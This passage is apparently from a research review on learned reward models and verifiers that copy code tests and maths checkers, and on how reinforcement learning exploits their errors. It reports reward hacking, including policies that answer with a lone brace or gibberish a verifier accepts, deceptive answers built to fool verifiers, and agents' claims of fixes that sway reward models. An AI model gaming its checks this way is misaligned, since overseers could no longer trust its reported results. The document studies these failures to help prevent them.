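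The mix of training data may also explain part of the difference in calibration. Two thirds of A's training attempts had passed, compared with a fifth of B's. The team measured calibration on attempts by the larger Qwen3-Coder model, which passes about two thirds of the time on these tasks. A copy trained mostly on failing attempts will tend to score such a strong model's attempts too low, even if it ranks them well. A separate comparison supports this. When the team kept the amount of data fixed and moved from two passes per failure to one pass per eight failures, the ECE on that model's attempts rose from 0.121 to 0.541. AUC fell only from 0.755 to 0.738, and the success rate of best-of-32 hardly changed.

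A and B differed in more than this ratio. Both learned from 20,000 attempts, but A's came from several models and several collections of tasks, while B's came from one collection and included none from the model family that the team later trained. B may have failed mainly because the policy's attempts were unlike its training data, which would also explain its low AUC and high ECE. Comparing two copies isn't enough to determine which property caused the collapse, but it does show that copies with equal gains from selection can have very different effects in training.

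### How much training data does a copy need?

Shum and colleagues also trained reward models on different amounts of data and measured how well each selected from up to 32 attempts at a task. Selecting from more attempts generally led to more solved tasks when the model had trained on more than about 20,000 attempts, but could lead to fewer when it had trained on fewer than 5,000. The decline is an example of best-of-N overoptimisation on real software tasks, with a reward model that imitates real tests. The team's explanation is similar to the winner's curse, and they add that a larger pool is more likely to contain an attempt unlike anything in the training data.

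Increasing the training data from 25,000 to 100,000 attempts improved selection only slightly, but it separated the scores of passing and failing attempts more clearly. Calibration also improved. A copy of the reward model trained on 500 attempts had an expected calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of the copy trained on 100,000. A developer who looked only at selection results would have stopped collecting data too early.

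### What does the copy base its score on?

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain and colleagues retrained their reward model with parts of its input removed. Using the model to choose among 26 attempts at each problem solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified when its input was the full record of each attempt. The figure fell to 37.6% when the input was only the final patch, even though the patch alone determines whether the tests pass.

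They also examined one failed attempt that the copy wrongly approved. The two passages that received the most attention were the agent's statements that it had reproduced the problem and fixed it. A policy in training could easily learn to write more statements like these. They conclude that the copy relies heavily on such statements, but their figures suggest a weaker conclusion. Removing only the agent's thoughts lowered the result to 41.4%, so most of the 5.2-point loss came from removing the commands and their output. That output can include the results of tests the agent ran, which are legitimate evidence.

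The same study found that the reward model and tests make different mistakes. The tests were the project's existing ones plus new ones written by a language model, since the official tests were reserved for the final evaluation. Choosing among attempts with these tests alone scored 43.7%. Many of the new tests gave the same result for good and bad patches, which left ties. The score rose to 51.0% when the reward model shortlisted the attempts, the tests chose from the shortlist, and the reward model broke ties.

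### Keeping the tests in the reward

Shum and colleagues carried this combination over to reinforcement learning. Their combined reward is

- 1 + R̂ if the attempt passes the tests,
- R̂ if the agent finishes but the tests fail,
- −0.5 + R̂ if the agent does not finish.

Since R̂ lies between 0 and 1, a passing attempt always receives at least 1 and a failing attempt at most 1, so no error in the reward model can put a failure above a success. The reward model only affects the order among successes and among failures, so the policy gets a signal even when all 16 attempts in a group fail.

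This limits the damage from a bad copy but doesn't rule out damage entirely. A policy that always fails but always gets R̂ = 1 would earn 1 on average, more than the 0.9 earned by a policy that passes half the time and has an average R̂ of 0.4.

The team trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with four different rewards and no KL penalty. The policy solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified when the reward combined SWE-RM with tests, and 51.8% with tests alone. With SWE-RM alone, it improved faster at first than with tests alone, but did worse in the later stages. The fourth reward was a poorly calibrated copy of SWE-RM that, according to the team, was about as good at selection. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks.

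| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated copy | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone was about as good as the tests. The poorly calibrated copy was far worse on every benchmark, but it had also learned from fewer attempts (5,000 instead of about 100,000), all from one collection of tasks and none by a model from the policy's own family.

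### Copies that match the tests or beat them

Zhu and colleagues got a larger gain from a reward model on contest problems. Their 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 37.01 on four benchmarks that run real tests when it was trained on tests, and 38.56 when it was trained on the reward model. Their 14-billion-parameter policy averaged 39.12 with tests and 43.35 with the reward model. So a policy trained on a reward model can do better on real tests than one trained on the tests. They credit the reward model's finer-grained scores.

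In the main experiment, the reward model scored attempts at the same problems it had been trained on. This made its task easier, because few of the attempts were probably very different from its training data. The reward model also beat the tests by 0.6 to 2.2 points on two collections of other problems, but language models had written those problems, and their tests were less reliable and so easier to beat.

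The size of the copy also mattered. Policies trained against copies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 35.40, 37.20 and 38.56, respectively. Only the policy trained against the smallest copy scored lower than the one trained with the real tests.

Two existing reward models did worse than the tests with both policies. With the smaller policy, SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model that doesn't copy any test suite, led to a score of 29.33. AceCodeRM, from *ACECODER* (2025), which copies automatically written tests, led to 33.19. When the team added 20,000 problems without tests, training against SkyworkRM collapsed and replies grew enormously long, while the policy trained against AceCodeRM got steadily worse. Training against the new copy remained stable and reached 39.60.

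Zhu and colleagues also kept a small rule-based check in the reward. A program first checks that the reply contains a single block of syntactically valid code. The reward is 0 if the reply fails and ln(1 + exp(R̂)) if it passes. The second value is always positive, so a reply that fails the check always scores lower than one that passes. Adding this check to SkyworkRM raised its result on one benchmark from 23.2 to 27.5. The team did not report a run of their own reward model without the check, so the check may account for part of the stability.

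Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, instead built a stronger copy by giving it a correct patch and letting it search the project's files, though it can't run anything. It writes a few questions about the fix, sends helper agents to find the answers in the code, and then gives a verdict. On 500 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, half of them successful, its AUC was 0.810, compared with 0.667 for the best earlier open copy, the DeepSWE Verifier. Exploring the project accounts for only a small part of this lead, because the AUC was already 0.783 when the copy asked no questions. The correct patch probably helps a lot.

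They then ran reinforcement learning from the same starting policy with three rewards. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| Real tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |
| Dockerless copy | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |

The better copy nearly matched the tests, while the weaker one brought no improvement. But even the real tests changed the policy's score by less than 4 points, so neither copy came under much optimisation pressure. Scoring took about 180 seconds per attempt, longer than with the DeepSWE Verifier, but this was only 7% of the total time because the attempts took so long. The benefit of using a copy was not having to build a working environment for every project.

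### Why did one policy collapse and others improve?

The reward models differed greatly in strength. Reddy M and Karmakar used a linear formula over surface features, while SWE-RM is a large language model that already encoded a great deal about code. Within single studies, stronger reward models also did better. The added strength came from a better model in the toy domain, more parameters in Zhu and colleagues' study, and more information in Zeng and colleagues' study.

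What the training data covers is probably just as important. The linear copy was trained only on the untrained policy's programs, so it had little or no evidence about the 17-token replies that the policy eventually converged on. The copy that beat the tests on contest problems was trained on data from every stage of an earlier training run. SWE-RM's training data came from several models of different ability.

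The best run by Shum and colleagues also kept the real tests in the reward. Keeping the tests can't be the whole explanation, because a run rewarded by SWE-RM alone did about as well as one rewarded by the tests. But the SWE-RM-only run weakened in its later stages, when a frozen copy should begin to fail. No experiment has varied strength, coverage and the presence of tests one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

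The successful runs also don't show how much drift occurred, because their main results are benchmark scores of the finished policies, not comparisons of R̂ and R during training.

In September 2026, Yao and colleagues tested SWE-RM by using it to choose among eight attempts by each of two newer models, which worked through different agent software. It raised the share of solved tasks from 58.6% with random choice to 61.6% for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and from 64.5% to 67.6% for Qwen 3.6 27B. A perfect selector would have reached 76.2% and 78.6%. With Nemotron, choosing among four attempts worked slightly better than choosing among eight. Shum and colleagues had reported gains of 7 to 10 points, but they used 32 attempts, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Yao and colleagues consider their results consistent with a shift away from the models and software SWE-RM learned from. Reinforcement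 learning causes a similar shift by changing the policy.

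## Do more accurate learned maths verifiers survive reinforcement learning?

By 2021, researchers were training models to imitate the answer checker in mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a language model on the school maths problems in GSM8K and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the key, even if the reasoning was flawed. Then they trained a second model, the verifier, to predict this label without the key, so it could judge solutions to new problems.

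Cobbe and colleagues found that picking the best of 100 solutions with the verifier helped about as much as making the solving model 30 times larger. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They suspected that larger pools were more likely to contain wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. A small verifier with a large solver did much better than a large verifier with a small solver, which suggested to them that verifiers often rely on coarse cues. This is weak evidence, because a larger solver also produces better solutions to choose from.

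Random mistakes by a verifier hurt selection more than training. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, randomly reversed 10% of an exact checker's verdicts on GSM8K. Best-of-32 selection lost 43% of its gain, but GRPO training had no measurable loss, with one run keeping 91% of the gain and another 106%. If only one of 32 answers is right, the damaged checker also approves about three wrong ones, so a random pick among the approved answers is right about 27% of the time. Training averages over many groups of answers, and random mistakes don't consistently favour any one kind of answer.

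When Hou rewarded only the format of the answer, the policy got the format right 97% of the time but kept just 16% to 30% of the gain. A policy can therefore tolerate many random errors, but it will learn any error that follows a pattern in the text, as a learned verifier's errors usually do.

### Correct answers that the rule rejects

The main reason to use a learned verifier in maths is that rule-based checkers reject many correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, since revised as *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on answers to problems from four training sets. They used GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 200.

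All three checkers had a precision of about 99% or more, so almost every answer they accepted was correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was lower, averaging 86% for the weakest checker and 92% to 93% for the other two. On the hardest set, Skywork-OR1, recall ranged from 78% to 88%. One rejected correct answer gave an angle as 45° where the answer key had π/4.

Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, because they solve problems with more complicated answers. A policy that improves during training may therefore receive no reward for a growing share of its correct answers.

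Formatting causes many wrongful rejections. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers on correct answers rewritten without changing their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. Spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures for the default version of Hugging Face's checker. That version accepted 79.9% of the rewrites, below the 93% recall that Huang and colleagues measured for Hugging Face's checker, but models produce such variants less often than Xin did. Simple text cleaning could fix most of these failures without a learned verifier.

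Xin also found a checker that allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more.

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which rejecting correct answers slowed early learning, and correcting these errors raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

In the hybrid design of Huang and colleagues, a learned verifier reviews only the answers that the rule rejects. If V is its verdict, 0 or 1, the reward is

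R̂ = max(R, V).

The learned verifier can restore reward that the rule wrongly withheld, but it can't take reward away from an answer the rule accepts. Any error it adds therefore gives an answer too much reward, which is the kind of error that optimisation exploits.

On a fixed set of answers, adding DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small off-the-shelf reasoning model, to Hugging Face's checker raised recall from about 93% to 96%, with precision still around 98%. The team then fine-tuned the model to make it a better verifier. They also tried general-verifier, a model of the same size that another team had trained to compare answers.

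They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and no KL penalty on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems. The policy averaged 41.0 on six maths benchmarks before training. At each saved checkpoint, GPT-4o judged the policy's answers to 1,000 sampled problems, which gave a reference reward to compare with the training reward. In the table, precision and recall refer only to answers that the rule-based verifier rejected.

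| Learned verifier added to the rule | Precision | Recall | Benchmark average after training | Did training reward split from GPT-4o's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 | No |
| Off-the-shelf reasoning model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | No |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | Yes |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | No |

Fine-tuning improved both precision and recall, yet the fine-tuned verifier was the one that failed. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped but GPT-4o's reward did not follow. Benchmark accuracy dropped and training eventually collapsed. (One sentence in the paper names the fine-tuned verifier as a stable one, but the reward curves show that it failed.)

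The average of 55.6 does not reflect this collapse because the team reported the best checkpoint from each run. Small differences between the averages also mean little. In the first version of the paper, the failed run averaged 58.1, close to the best hybrid's 58.3. The revised averages are lower because the team now scores one small benchmark on 32 attempts per problem instead of one. The team also used a rule to score the benchmarks. In the first version, the best hybrid led the rule-based verifier by 3.2 points under that scoring, but by 2.0 when GPT-4o scored the benchmarks.

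The failure itself is better established, because it recurred on two other training sets. On Skywork-OR1, the fine-tuned verifier's reward diverged from GPT-4o's at about step 400, and the policy trained with that verifier averaged 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the rule and 60.6 for general-verifier. On a broader set that included physics and finance, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps. That policy scored 35.9 on a test of graduate-level science questions, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4, while the policies trained with the rule and general-verifier scored 41.4 and 45.0.

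Accuracy on labelled answers was some guide to which verifiers would survive, since general-verifier was the most accurate of the three learned verifiers and never failed in these runs. But it did not reveal that fine-tuning had made the team's own verifier less safe. Shum and colleagues similarly found that two early versions of SWE-RM were equally good at selection, but one worked better than the other in training.

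### Why did the fine-tuned verifier fail?

The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of meaningless characters. In one case the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy gave only an opening brace. The verifier accepted this answer, and its output described the brace as a set containing 0.3.

This verifier was trained to agree with GPT-4o rather than with the rule. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems, generated eight answers to each with a 32-billion-parameter model, and asked GPT-4o whether each answer matched the key. The small model then judged the same answers several times, and the team kept only the judgements that agreed with GPT-4o, which left about 20,000 examples for fine-tuning.

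GPT-4o therefore supplied both the labels for fine-tuning and the reference reward during reinforcement learning. The split at step 450 between the fine-tuned verifier and GPT-4o was the same kind of drift that occurs when a verifier imitates a rule-based program. A capable model generated the training answers as solutions to the problems, so they probably included few single symbols or strings of random characters.

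The team then tested the verifiers on 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Fine-tuning raised the average success rate of these attacks from 12.3% to 18.8%. The rate was 7.7% for general-verifier and below 1% for two versions of xVerify. xVerify is a discriminative verifier, which means it gives its verdict without writing its reasoning first. In a training run with the larger xVerify, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's for 550 steps.

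Huang and colleagues suggest that deceptive text can disrupt a verifier's written reasoning. Similarly, Raychev and colleagues' policies usually did better with judges that didn't reason first. But xVerify had also learned from about 190,000 examples, nearly ten times as many as the fine-tuned verifier, so it may not be robust only because it doesn't write out its reasoning.

The attack rates also don't fully explain which verifier failed. Meaningless text fooled the fine-tuned verifier 10.6% of the time, less often than it fooled the off-the-shelf model (20.8%) or general-verifier (18.1%), yet no policy exploited those two. A verifier can have a low average rate and still accept one string nearly every time, but a policy has to produce that string before it can learn to repeat it.

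*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted errors in an exact checker for simple reasoning tasks. As Gupta and Joshi summarise the results, the damage depended on how much extra reward the error gave and how often the policy triggered it at the start of training. An error that rewarded the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit an error that gave reward only half the time, presumably because it could get more reward by solving the problem. Overall error rates did not predict these outcomes well.

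### Departures that correct the rule

The hybrid maths verifier is meant to depart from its rule. If the rule rejects a correct answer and the learned verifier accepts it, R̂ − R is 1 but R − W is −1, where W is again the score the designer would give on reflection. The two errors cancel, and the policy gets the correct reward. If the learned verifier instead accepts a meaningless string that the rule rejects, R̂ − R is also 1 but R − W is 0, so the whole difference is error.

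The precision figures in the table above are the shares of departures that were corrections before reinforcement learning began: 68% for the off-the-shelf model, 73% after fine-tuning and 90% for general-verifier. R̂ − R may not reveal a change in this share during reinforcement learning.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) worked with answers such as matrices, equations and piecewise functions, which have many equivalent forms. Hugging Face's rule-based checker could reject a correct formula because it used m instead of n as an index. The team collected cases where this checker disagreed with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had two people judge them, and kept the 168 on which both people agreed.

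The annotators agreed with o3 in 94% of these cases. Of the 75 answers that the rule rejected and o3 accepted, 70 were correct. Of the 93 that the rule accepted and o3 rejected, only 5 were correct. The rule's near-perfect precision on simple answers may therefore not hold for complicated ones. The team deliberately sampled equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, so these figures don't show how often either kind occurs.

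They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with three verifiers, on either DeepScaleR, where most answers are short, or their own Principia Collection, where every answer is a mathematical object. Before this training, the policy averaged 13.31 across maths and science benchmarks.

| Training problems | Rule | general-verifier | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 28.67 | 29.93 | 30.45 |
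| Principia Collection | 16.30 | 9.54 | 31.80 |

The choice of verifier made little difference when answers were easy to check, but when they were hard to check, training with GPT-OSS-120B, a strong general-purpose model, raised scores by 18.5 points, compared with 3 for the rule-based verifier. GPT-OSS-120B had also generated the problems and their reference answers, so it may have been better than another model at judging answers in its own notation. That can't explain the whole gain, because the benchmarks came from other sources.

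The result for general-verifier is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiments, because it had helped in all three runs by Huang and colleagues but here left the policy worse than before training. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, the score fell from 12.5 to 0.42. General-verifier had agreed with the annotators on 83% of the disputed cases, and GPT-OSS-120B on 95%. The rule had agreed on only 6%, yet it trained a better policy than general-verifier did. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, and those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The pattern is similar, but the percentages are hard to compare because the test sets differ.

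Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. Their benchmark scores don't show whether the policy exploited general-verifier or learned from too many wrong verdicts. If it exploited the verifier, the difficulty of the problems may have contributed, because a policy that can solve few of them has more to gain from a trick that works only some of the time.

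## What does a high overall correlation guarantee away from the training data?

Many developers check a copy's correlation with the rule on held-out outputs before using it. Best-of-N can go badly wrong even when this correlation is 0.999, as in the earlier example with one overrated output in 10,000. But a high correlation does guarantee something if optimisation keeps the policy close to the one that produced the held-out outputs.

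### A lower bound on the gain in R

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how much it guarantees. Let r be the correlation between R̂ and R on outputs from a reference policy π₀, with r above zero. Let ΔR̂ and ΔR be the changes in the average scores when a new policy π replaces π₀, each measured in standard deviations of that score under π₀. Then

ΔR ≥ ( ΔR̂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ) / r.

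Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which, like the KL divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved:

χ² = E[(π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)²], with y drawn from π₀.

It is zero when the two policies are identical. The bound requires that π never produces an output that π₀ could not have produced.

The proof is short. Rescale both scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π₀, call them Ẑ and Z, and let e = Ẑ − rZ. Under π₀, e averages zero and has variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Under the new policy its average is

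E_π[e] = E_π₀[ e · (π/π₀ − 1) ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, which here is √(1 − r²) · √χ². Since E_π[e] also equals ΔR̂ − rΔR, rearranging gives the bound.

The proof doesn't assume that the scores are Gaussian or that the errors are independent of R. Although the bound divides by r, a weaker correlation doesn't guarantee a larger gain. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain can never exceed √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which is 0.72√χ² for r = 0.95 and only 0.27√χ² for r = 0.5.

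### Best-of-N with a correlation of 0.95

Best-of-N changes the probability of an output according to its place in the copy's ranking. An output that scores higher than a fraction u of the policy's outputs becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before. Squaring this, averaging over u and subtracting 1 gives

χ² = N²/(2N − 1) − 1,

which is roughly N/2. If R̂ is Gaussian, ΔR̂ is the expected largest of N standard Gaussian draws. The table compares the guaranteed gain with the gain when R̂ and R are jointly Gaussian, both for r = 0.95 and in standard deviations of R.

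| N | χ² | Guaranteed gain in R | Gain if the scores are jointly Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| 256 | 127 | none | 2.7 |

The guaranteed improvement is largest at about N = 16 and falls to zero at about N = 145. At N = 256 the formula gives −0.73, so a correlation of 0.95 doesn't rule out a fall of that size. The formula doesn't predict that fall, and a copy with jointly Gaussian errors would still be improving the policy's outputs at N = 256. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct a task where some policy improves both scores but the bound is zero or negative for every policy.

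The bound is fairly close to the worst case, though. In the example with one overrated output in 10,000, best-of-N with 10,000 candidates gained 1.4 standard deviations of R, while the bound guarantees a gain of a little over 1.

That calculation uses the exact correlation, which a developer has to estimate. In the example, if the held-out test includes no samples from the overrated region, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1. With r = 1, the bound would wrongly guarantee that R rises as much as R̂.

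Raising the correlation r extends the guarantee slowly. The term subtracted from ΔR̂ grows roughly as √N, so if N rises a hundredfold, 1 − r² must fall a hundredfold to keep that term constant. For example, r would have to rise from 0.95 to 0.9995.

Reinforcement learning can lose the guarantee much faster than best-of-N, because χ² is at least e^KL − 1. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from π₀ therefore has a χ² of at least 22,000. With r = 0.95, the copy's average score would have to rise by more than 46 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any gain in R.

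Laidlaw and colleagues studied five tasks in which a substitute reward correlated with the true reward under a sensible reference policy. In all five, reinforcement learning on the substitute alone produced a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, the true reward was based on total commuting time and the substitute on average speed. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. Four of the five substitutes were hand-written formulas, so they show how a correlation can fail but not how often this happens with a learned copy. The fifth was a small reward model standing in for a larger one, and in that task the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2.

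### EPIC

Plain correlation can also understate how similar two reward functions are. In tasks with many steps, such as steering a robot, two functions can give quite different scores at each step and still have the same best policy. Suppose each state s has a value Φ(s), and moving from s to s′ earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Whatever the robot gains by arriving at a state it loses again on leaving. Over a long run only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the policy can't affect. Researchers call such additions potential shaping.

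Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a comparison that ignores shaping, called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It first replaces each reward function by a standard version,

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where a is the action taken and S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random. Any shaping cancels out of this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones.

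When a task consists of a single reply to a prompt, EPIC standardises rewards by subtracting the average score of random replies to the same prompt. A learned reward model that only detected which prompts were hard would correlate well with the rule-based verifier before this subtraction, but that agreement would not count under EPIC.

Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on regret, which is how much reward one loses by using the best policy for the wrong reward function. It is at most

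16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward, and K is large enough that neither function's best policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the test data. The bound is loose. Even with K = 1 and γ = 0, a correlation of 0.95 allows a regret of 2.5 times ‖R‖₂. Its main value is in showing that the same correlation means less as the optimised policy moves away from the test data, since K then grows. The team also point out that no distance between reward functions can give a minimum regret for every environment. If actions have no effect on what happens next, for instance, every policy earns the same.

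They showed how much the choice of data matters with a deliberately deceptive reward function called Mirage. In their maze, a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with a network trained by regression on the true reward. That network is a copy in the sense used here.

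| Reward function | EPIC distance, random movements | EPIC distance, expert's movements | EPIC distance, mixture | True return after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2, so the learned copy was almost as good. But Mirage looked better than the copy on random movements alone, and also on an expert's alone. Random movement rarely gets around the wall to the spot, and the expert has no reason to go there. The problem showed up on the mixture, which often got past the wall and then strayed from the goal. The distance corresponds to a correlation of 0.9994 on random movements and 0.68 on the mixture.

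Broader data can cause another problem. EPIC's first step pairs states at random, which includes transitions that can never happen in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward function outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of EPIC's kind is sound, so a small distance does not guarantee a small loss of return relative to the range between the best and worst possible returns.

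### When 0.12 beats 0.50

The Gaussian model predicts that selecting with a learned copy achieves a share ρ of the gain from selecting with the rule itself, where ρ is the correlation between the two. Reddy M and Karmakar found that this prediction could be wrong in either direction. In their larger toy domain, the weak copy had a correlation of about 0.50 but achieved 32% of the rule's score at N = 4,096. The share fell short of the correlation on 76% of the 120 tasks. The correlation was still some guide to which tasks would go better, since its rank correlation with the share was 0.59.

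Language models that judged real Python programs without running them showed the opposite pattern. Their judgments had a correlation of only about 0.12 with real test results, yet when they chose among 32 programs, their choices scored 0.74 times as high as the best available. These judges had not learned from test results, so they were not copies of the tests, but they can be compared with the tests in the same way.

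Pearson correlation, the usual kind, measures how well a straight line relates two scores, but best-of-N uses only their order. Suppose the rule's score R is standard Gaussian and the learned copy's score is R̂ = e^(2R). The copy orders every pair of outputs correctly, so best-of-N picks the same output with either score, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.27. The language-model judges gave coarse scores that bunched near the top of the scale, which lowers the Pearson correlation without necessarily changing the order.

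Reddy M and Karmakar therefore restated the prediction in terms of ranks. They assumed that the ranks of R̂ and R are related in the same way as the ranks of two jointly Gaussian variables, a relationship called a Gaussian copula. Its single parameter can be estimated from the rank correlation. They then simulated best-of-N by drawing pairs of ranks, converting each rank of R into an actual value of R from the data, and keeping the pair with the highest rank of R̂. On 21 problems, the resulting predictions of how well the judge's choices would score had a median error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 79 points for predictions based on Pearson correlation.

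Using ranks may not account for all of that improvement. If 60% of the programs passed, and nearly every set of 32 contained at least one that passed, a judge that chose at random would still score about 0.6 times as high as one that always chose the best program. The simulation accounts for this because it uses the actual distribution of R, while the Gaussian formula compares gains over the average and would give zero for a random judge.

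Using ranks helped much less in the toy domain, where a median error of 13.7 points remained and the improvement over Pearson correlation was not statistically significant. The copy's errors there depended on particular features of the programs. A Gaussian copula can't represent a group of bad programs that all rank near the top, because its one parameter sets how the ranks are related across the whole distribution. In the example with one overrated output in 10,000, the rank correlation is also above 0.999, so a prediction based on it would miss the collapse too.

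A developer can also improve a copy's average accuracy without making it better at selection. Reddy M and Karmakar fitted an increasing curve that converted a judge's scores into expected test results. On new problems, this cut the average error by 30%. But an increasing curve doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-N results did not improve. The judge's scores had been too low on average, so the correction raised them, including those of programs it already overrated. In the worst cases, the average overrating rose from 0.52 to 0.76.

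### Accuracy and regret

By 2024, the standard way to judge a reward model for language was by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, meaning how often it preferred the better of two replies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this accuracy predicted the regret of policies trained on the reward models. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs.

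For each pair they optimised a policy against the substitute and another against the true reward, with the same settings. The result was the share of the possible improvement that the substitute achieved,

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)),

where J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π was optimised against the substitute and π* against the true reward.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, run without a KL penalty. More accurate substitutes tended to produce better policies, but two with similar accuracy could produce quite different ones. With one model as the true reward, almost no substitute caused the true score to fall as N grew, but with another, nearly all of them did, even at similar levels of accuracy.

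Wen and colleagues then looked for a better test and found that collecting five replies per prompt instead of two helped somewhat. With five replies, Pearson and rank correlation predicted almost equally well, at 0.66 each for best-of-N and 0.68 to 0.69 for PPO. Reddy M and Karmakar found otherwise, probably because the ten reward models here had the same design and training method, so their scores had similar distributions. Calibration error, which Shum and colleagues recommended for their coding reward model, predicted almost nothing here, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

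The quality of the replies in the test made more difference. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test compared middling replies with poor ones. For PPO, it did so when the test compared very good replies with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further up the true reward's ranking, so mistakes among good replies matter more.

The kind of prompt mattered too. When the policy's task was mathematics, accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-N outcome, compared with 0.24 for accuracy on coding prompts. PPO showed no such pattern, and even accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with the PPO result on maths.

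These experiments are a better guide to copies trained on randomly flipped labels than to copies of a program, whose errors tend to follow patterns in the outputs. Random flips are less likely to make a copy consistently overrate a group of similar outputs.

### Did the search create the gap?

A gap between two scores after optimisation doesn't prove that the optimiser found new errors. Chemists have disagreed about this in drug design, where a generator proposes molecules and a classifier predicts whether they will act on a chosen protein.

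Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether molecule generators exploit the particular classifier they are optimised against. They split each of three datasets in half and trained three random forests. The generator optimised the score of a forest trained on one half. The other two forests served only as controls, one trained on the same half with a different random seed and one trained on the other half. The optimised score rose, while the control scores ended much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the model and its data, and suggested stopping when the control scores stop rising.

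Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, checked whether two forests trained on different halves of the data agreed before any optimisation. They held out a tenth of each dataset and added close chemical relatives of those molecules to get smoother estimates. The gap between the two forests' scores grew with the score from the forest later used for optimisation, reaching about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. On one dataset, the molecules that this forest scored highest, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored less than 0.2 on the other. A generator that only produced more molecules like these would create a large gap without exploiting anything new.

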